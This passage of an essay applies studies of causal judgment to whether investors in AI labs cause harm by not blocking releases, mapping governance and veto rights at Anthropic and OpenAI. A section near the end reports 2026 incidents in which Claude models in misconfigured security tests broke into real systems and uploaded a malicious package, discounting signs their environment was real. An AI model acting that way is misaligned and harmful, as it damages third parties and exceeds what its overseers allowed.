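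Hitchcock and Knobe's story of the pharmacist and the doctor is evidence that blame isn't the whole explanation, and so are cases with no human wrongdoer. Clarke and colleagues told 144 people about a collision in which a faulty traffic light showed green to both drivers. Agreement that the fault was a cause averaged 6.13, compared with 4.24 for Rachel's driving and 4.58 for her not stopping. They also describe an experiment by Hitchcock and Knobe in which a machine short-circuits because two wires touch a battery at once. People agreed that the wire in the wrong place caused the short circuit (4.9) but not the wire in the right place (2.7). People don't resent wires, although, as Clarke and colleagues point out, they sometimes say that a faulty part is "to blame".

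Güver and Kneer found the best evidence that blame distorts some judgments. In their main story, Mark is smoking at a festival when Lauren launches colored powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. His cigarette ignites it, and the fire injures several people. In one version, no rule applies to Mark. In the others, he breaks a ban on smoking, breaks a ban on going topless, or ignores a request that everyone wear a green cap for a world record attempt.

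Each of the 195 participants in the first experiment read one version. In the second, 287 people each compared the version without a rule to one of the others. The table shows how much breaking the rule changed ratings of Mark as a cause, in standard deviations.

| Rule Mark broke | Each person read one version | Each person compared two versions |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 (not significant) |
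| Wear a green cap | 0.45 | 0.04 (not significant) |

People who read only the version with the missing cap called Mark more of a cause than people who read about no rule, even though a missing cap can't start a fire. When participants saw both versions, more than 80% rated him equally causal in each. On reflection, they seem to have considered the cap irrelevant, so its earlier effect looks like a bias.

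The smoking ban's effect, by contrast, shrank but remained substantial. In another story, sparks from construction work set fire to trash bags that Mark left outside his building. When he used gray bags although the city required blue ones, his causal rating rose by 1.08 standard deviations among people who read only one version of the story, and by 0.40 among those who compared two. So comparing versions doesn't always remove the bias, and defenders of the blame explanation could say that part of the remaining effect of relevant rules is also bias.

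Güver and Kneer also found that once they controlled for how much people blamed Mark, the broken rules no longer had a significant effect on how strongly people rated him as a cause. This fits the blame explanation, but people answered both questions in the same survey, so their causal judgments may have shaped their blame instead.

Most plausibly, people give weight to whether someone broke a rule connected with the harm, and then give extra weight because they disapprove of that person. The experiments can't determine whether the rule matters because it is part of the concept of causation or because people read "cause" as "is responsible". Either way, an investigator can defend citing Fund A's agreement to block models that failed their safety tests, but not an unrelated scandal at the fund.

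Güver and Kneer cite work by Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips, who found that people don't call someone more of a cause for breaking a rule unknowingly. If the lab hid the failed test from Fund A, many readers would stop seeing the fund's silence as a cause. The silence could still be a cause on McGrath's proposal, even though the fund would not be to blame. The investigator should state both points, or readers may think the investigator is accusing an innocent fund.

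### Companies and AI systems

None of these experiments involved a silent investor, but recent studies of companies and machines suggest how people might judge one. These studies mostly measure blame, so they are better evidence about what could distort a causal judgment than about the judgment itself.

*Ambiguous Actorhood* (Knight and Goldstein, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of Americans about Fincorp, a fictional financial company involved in tax evasion. The 802 people in the analysis read that Fincorp had acted alone, through a subsidiary, or through a joint venture with a complicated structure. On a scale from 1 to 5, blame for Fincorp averaged 4.62, 4.22 and 3.94, respectively. Even when the tax authorities were investigating Fincorp itself, blame in the joint-venture version averaged only about 4.1.

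The average blame for each company involved also fell, so the blame Fincorp avoided didn't simply move to its partners. People found it harder to tell who was responsible, and they saw Fincorp as having less control. Some of this may be reasonable, since a company in a joint venture often has less control. But an investor could benefit from the same uncertainty if it held its veto through a chain of subsidiaries that all took orders from one office.

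Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied accidents involving people and autonomous machines. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, blaming one more meant blaming the other less. Causal judgments about Janet and Kate did not trade off this way, since nearly everyone counted both women as causes when both had a duty. An angry reader who puts all the blame on the lab's model may therefore excuse Fund A, although the model's fault doesn't show that a veto would have failed.

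Distance may also protect investors from blame. In four experiments with 1,777 people, *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) found that people trace the origin of a chain of actions back to the second degree of separation. The study concerned behavior that spreads from one person to another. If people trace other chains equally far, they might trace the outage to the model and then to the lab's decision, and stop there, one step short of the fund's silence.

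### Checking a judgment about an investor

An investigator who dislikes Fund A should write a second version of the case with a different investor, such as a teachers' pension fund. The veto, the agreement, the failed test and what the investor knew about it should stay the same. Comparing the two versions works better than trying to judge one fairly, as the green cap shows. If the pension fund's silence looks like an unfortunate lapse and Fund A's looks like the cause of the outage, the difference comes from the investigator's opinion of the investors.

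Sympathy can also distort the result. PsyPost's *Why are some people less outraged by corporate misdeeds?* describes a proposal that people who favor hierarchy between social groups see offending companies as less able to plan and act with intention, and so blame them less. Adding a second assessor with different politics is an easy precaution.

The verdict should change if the investor's duty or power changes. If the pension fund had only a right to receive safety reports, an investigator would be right to treat it differently from a fund that could refuse consent. An investigator who tried to remove every effect of norms would return to Lewis's list, which includes Billionaire E.

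Other errors call for different checks:

1. Irrelevant misconduct. Remove it from the file before anyone judges causation. If Fund A also underpaid its cleaners, that belongs in another report.
2. Hindsight. Güver and Kneer found that people judged an accident more foreseeable once they knew it had happened. Give one assessor only the documents that existed before the release, and ask how likely an outage seemed.
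3. Too much faith in the missing act. Estimate whether a refusal would have worked before discussing whether the fund had a duty to refuse.
4. A confusing company structure. Find out who could actually have given the instruction to refuse consent, and treat companies that obey the same person as one party.
5. Blame that shifts between parties. Judge each investor's omission separately before comparing it with the lab's conduct or the model's faults.

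Assessors should also avoid asking only "Did Fund A cause the outage?", since people may hear that as a question about responsibility. It is clearer to ask whether the outage would have happened if the fund had refused consent, whether the fund was supposed to refuse, and whether it deserves blame for not refusing. Assessors who agree on the first two answers but not the third can still sign the same finding about the cause, because they disagree only about blame.

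## Who could say no at Anthropic and OpenAI

Fund A held one veto with a clear purpose, but the backers of real AI labs hold various combinations of shares, board rights, loans and supply contracts, and few of these rights explicitly cover releases. Two labs have disclosed enough to try the method on: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must also consider the interests of people "materially affected" by the company. That could cover a hospital whose network a Claude model disabled. Investors don't take on this duty by buying shares, because it falls on the directors.

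### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners. These Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one.

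Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in Class N shares, according to the final prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). A day earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gave slightly higher projections from the preliminary filing. The final figures were lower because Anthropic sold more shares than planned, and Google's $10 billion bought fewer shares at the final price of $83 than it would have at the assumed $74. They are still too high by less than 0.2 points each, because they leave out 147 million extra shares that the underwriting banks bought under an option.

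Anthropic's seven co-founders control general shareholder votes through one Class F share, which belongs to a company they own. It carries 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits, while all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so 50.1% understates their voting power. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

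Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. The trust has five places, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and the sitting trustees choose new members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair, and the other members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four choices needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

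None of these votes is on whether to release a model. The trust influences the company mainly through the directors it picks. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing expressly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy, although a few days earlier Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had described it as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

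To stop a release, the trust would usually have to persuade its directors or replace them with people who would vote for a delay. This would be much slower than refusing consent, and the result might not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold a separate class of share that votes only on limited matters. Before calling the trust's inaction a cause, an investigator would have to find out whether the founders and employees would have united to overrule the trust on that release, and whether they could have done so in time.

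### When the trust must approve

The trust does have something close to a veto in one situation, through Anthropic's safety policy rather than through shares. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2. Under this policy, the company writes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead.

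*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes an exception. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report before the company can go ahead if its case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. This argument is a version of the defence that the harm would have happened anyway.

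In the earlier equations, the plan goes ahead only if the board and the trust both approve it. Either can stop it, so if both approve a report they should have rejected, each body's failure to refuse has a degree of responsibility of 1. The policy also assigns them the decision, so on McGrath's proposal, refusing approval would be the normal way to stop the plan, and the trust would be in nearly the same position as Fund A.

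But the exception is narrow. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that a model is safe enough by itself, without comparing it to other companies' models, the policy doesn't require the trust to approve the report. Whether the trust has a say therefore depends largely on who decides that a report relies "heavily" on the comparison. Sharma recommends that investors ask who ensures the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

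The policy is also easier to change than a charter. Anthropic calls it a voluntary framework and issued three versions of it between April 29 and July 8, 2026.

For other releases, Anthropic's internal testers first study whether the model could help cyberattackers, and managers then decide case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If they saw a serious warning and kept quiet, they would breach a duty of their role, but that alone wouldn't show that the release depended on their silence. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that managers defer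 to the board on such questions.

Shareholders who think the trust is failing have little chance of forcing it to act. To enforce the trust agreement in court, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year beforehand and keep them until the case ends. That percentage excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but Class N shares carry no general vote, so they don't count toward the threshold. An investor who first bought shares on November 19, 2026 could not qualify before November 2027, however many it bought.

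A small shareholder therefore can't sue under that agreement over a release in early 2027, so not suing under it isn't an omission. The 10% rule doesn't cover every kind of shareholder lawsuit, however. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' company also have separate rights to enforce the agreement, so their inaction deserves more attention than the public's.

### The director elected by preferred shareholders

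Until the listing, Anthropic's outside investors had a seat on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as of October 7. Holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats.

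Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required certain decisions to have the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or at least 61% of the board, which means five directors on a full board of seven. If the preferred shareholders' director refused, five of the other six could still approve the decision, so that director could block it only if two others also refused. If everyone approved, that director's failure to refuse would have a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

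That result would be useful if anyone outside the company knew which decisions the rule covered, but the list was in a private agreement. It may have included model releases, or only financial matters such as borrowing and selling the company. If it covered only financial matters, the rule gave the director no say over safety.

By October 2026 the rule was no longer in the charter. A protection against dilution remained, which applied to certain new share issues that the director didn't approve, but it had nothing to do with releases. The seat stopped being a preferred shareholders' seat when the company listed, because the general vote now elects every director whom the trust doesn't choose, and the founders hold a majority of that vote.

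If a model released in 2025 caused harm, an investigator would still need to see the private list.

### Money and computing

Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, but they can influence it in other ways. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much computing it uses. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from selling Claude through cloud marketplaces, where customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy it on their existing accounts.

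Anthropic's large spending commitments show how much it needs its suppliers, but not that a supplier has the right to switch off the computers because it dislikes a safety test. Unless the contract allows this, withholding computing would be a breach, and Anthropic might not believe the threat. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs or those of other customers first, so suppliers have some practical freedom over capacity. But Anthropic has several suppliers, whereas Company C was the lab's only one, which is why its threat would have worked.

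It might be easier to show that a more modest act would have prevented harm. Suppose Amazon had declined to offer a new model in its marketplace. Anthropic could still have released it elsewhere, but a hospital that buys all its software through Amazon might never have installed it. That hospital's outage could then depend on Amazon's decision to carry the model, even though the model's release didn't depend on that decision. The investigator would need to know whether Amazon's contract allows it to refuse a model and whether the hospital would have bought the model from someone else.

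Financing gives backers less influence than it did before the listing. Google had conditionally agreed to provide up to another $20 billion, and its $10 billion share purchase counted toward that, so $10 billion remains. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales and has roughly $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 30. A threat to hold back $10 billion would matter less to a company with that much cash, although cash can't immediately replace chips.

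The conditions on this money concern growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google's funding can depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's depends on computing capacity. A revenue target may give managers a reason to release a model sooner, because a delay for more testing could lose them both sales and financing. If it did, the complaint against Google would be that it imposed the condition, which is an act. But revenue targets are common in business, and setting one is very different from pressing a lab to skip a test.

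Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Causation by omission depends on whether a supplier could have done so, and no published figure settles that.

### OpenAI

It is easier to identify who can stop a release at OpenAI. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the October 2025 restructuring, which left the non-profit OpenAI Foundation with 26% of the commercial company. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that has met the company's own safety thresholds.

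OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough after advice from an internal group, and the committee can then intervene. The committee's power has an explicit safety purpose and covers releases in general, so it resembles Fund A's veto more closely than any power at Anthropic does. If the committee knew about a failed test and let the release go ahead, its inaction would be a cause on McGrath's proposal, as long as a decision to halt the release would have stood.

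The committee would have the same authority if the foundation owned 1% of the company instead of 26%. A large stake may even make the foundation less willing to act, since, unlike Anthropic's trustees, it profits from successful releases. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, worries about this because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

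A halt at OpenAI might not hold. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors pressed hard for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode isn't a direct precedent for a blocked release. But it shows that investors and employees can help undo a decision that a board had the right to make.

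That pressure is also the best guide to what Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, two of OpenAI's main outside backers, might be able to do. Neither can appoint a majority of the directors, or keep one in office against the foundation's wishes, because the foundation has power over every seat. Any right to delay or refuse a release would have to come from their investment or supply contracts. An investigator who hasn't seen those contracts shouldn't assume either way whether such a right exists. The file should have two entries for Microsoft, because it also bought non-voting shares in Anthropic.

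### The verdicts

Suppose one of these labs releases a model in December 2026 despite a serious safety warning, and the model does damage. Each party in the table could have objected but didn't. The table shows whether that failure to object counts as a cause of the damage on Lewis's account, which requires only that the damage depended on it, and on McGrath's, which also requires that it violated a norm.

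| Party | Stake | Power to block a release | Assigned safety duty | Cause for Lewis? | Cause for McGrath? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, non-voting | No vote; could try to use its contracts | None binding; the UN Principles call on it to use its influence | Only if its influence would have prevented the harm | Only if that is so and it knew of the warning |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic, non-voting | As for Amazon | As for Amazon | As for Amazon | As for Amazon |
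| Anthropic's public shareholders | Class A shares; all Class A together has 49.9% of general votes | None | None | No | No |
| Founders' company | One share with 50.1% of general votes | None directly; elects three of seven directors | None over releases | Only if new directors would have stopped it | Probably not |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Shares as a founder | Yes, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
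| Long-Term Benefit Trust, when it must approve the Risk Report | No claim on profits | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its refusal would have held | Yes, if its refusal would have held |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, otherwise | No claim on profits | Only through the directors it elects | General oversight | Only if new directors would have stopped it in time | Doubtful |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Yes, through its safety committee | Yes | Yes, if the halt would have held | Yes, if the halt would have held |
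| Microsoft and SoftBank | Minority stakes in OpenAI | No control of the board; contracts may add rights | Depends on their contracts; the UN Principles apply | Not established | Not established |

Beebee, Dowe and Moore would again group the parties as Lewis does, but would not call any of them causes. On Sartorio's approach, Anthropic's directors may also be responsible for their joint failure to vote for a delay.

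The trust has two rows because its ordinary power is poorly suited to stopping one release. Trustees are supposed to choose good directors and remove bad ones, which is a normal way to change how a company behaves over several years. Replacing the board a few days before a launch is not a normal way to stop it. If the trust had kept the same directors through a series of ignored warnings, its failure to replace them would be a much better candidate for a cause of harm.

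The founders are in a similar position. As owners of the special share, they vote on directors and shareholder proposals, but those votes don't normally decide a release. Dario Amodei's responsibility comes from his job as chief executive. If he left that job but kept his part of the special share, he would move from the fifth row to the fourth.

Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering would place Anthropic's chief executive above Amazon and Google, for the same reason it placed Fund A above Company C. It can't rank him against the trust unless we also judge whose failure was worse. The trust's failure would be less serious if he had sent it a Risk Report that played down the warning.

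### The break-ins of 2026

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

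The obvious ways to prevent the break-ins were technical. The people who set up and ran the tests could have cut the test environment off from the internet, or watched the model and stopped it when it reached an outside system. A backer could have prevented the break-ins only by getting those people to act differently.

The table above describes Anthropic after the listing, so it doesn't show whether any backer should have acted during the summer. The company had no public shareholders then, and the founders' special share didn't exist. The board was also different, because one of the trust's four directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May and his seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, so the trust lacked the majority that its rights allowed. The chief executive could normally break a tie.

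Taking the backers in turn:

- **Amazon and Google.** Neither had a right that would have brought the network settings of a security test before it for a decision. If the tests ran on their computers, Lewis would count their failure to withhold computing as a cause, as he would for the power company. On McGrath's proposal it isn't one, because nobody expects a supplier to inspect its customer's test environments.
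- **The preferred shareholders.** Their director had one vote on a board of six. Setting up a test is ordinary management, and a board would hear about it only if someone raised it.
- **The trust.** It had no authority over daily management. It did face one decision every month, which was whether to fill the empty seat. But a seventh director could have prevented the break-ins only by learning how the tests worked, noticing the fault or asking the right question, and getting someone to fix it. Without evidence of that, the vacancy was not a cause. It would matter far more if the board had split three to three over a dangerous release.
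- **The founders.** As shareholders they had nothing to decide. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had a duty under the safety policy to judge whether risk assessments were adequate. Whether that makes his inaction a cause depends on what he knew about the tests and when.

The board and the trust could have learned of the matter through a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the isolation of models during training and evaluation, which gave reviewers a reason to ask whether the test environments were closed. But the report is dated August, and the company had already disclosed the break-in on July 30, so refusing to approve the report could not have prevented the break-in. An earlier report might have given them a better chance to prevent it, if that report covered these tests and needed the trust's approval.

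When the break-ins happened therefore matters more than when Anthropic disclosed them. If all four happened before anyone noticed the fault, the directors and trustees had no warning. If one happened after the board learned of the first, not suspending testing until someone had checked every connection would be an omission worth investigating. The first people to answer for it would be the managers who ran the tests and the directors responsible for overseeing safety.

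On the present evidence, the break-ins don't support a finding against any investor as an investor. Investors can be causes, but nobody has shown that any of them was asked to make a decision about the tests.

### What private agreements could change

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its October filing, including the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement. Three weeks earlier, loops had listed the trust agreement among the documents that were not public. But Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity figures tied to Amazon's, chip prices and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares. US securities rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors.

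Most of those gaps concern how much influence a backer had, not whether it had a veto. If Google's next payment depended on a revenue target that Anthropic was about to miss, a call from Google asking for a delay would have been unusually persuasive, since only Google could have promised to waive the target. If Anthropic had passed the target months earlier, the call might have had no effect.

Older agreements could change a verdict completely. The best example is the list of decisions that once needed the approval of the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board. There was also a voting agreement, private as of October 7, which loops thought might limit the trust's choice of directors. If it did, the trust may have had less power before the listing than its four seats suggest, and some of the responsibility would move to whoever could insist on a particular candidate.

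An investor with no apparent power could count as a cause if it held an undisclosed veto, and a trust or committee that seemed able to stop the release could be cleared if someone else had an undisclosed right to override it. The investigator should therefore ask each backer for its investment agreement, any side letters, its supply contract and its record of what the lab told it before the release. If a backer refuses, the entry should read "not established" and name the missing document.
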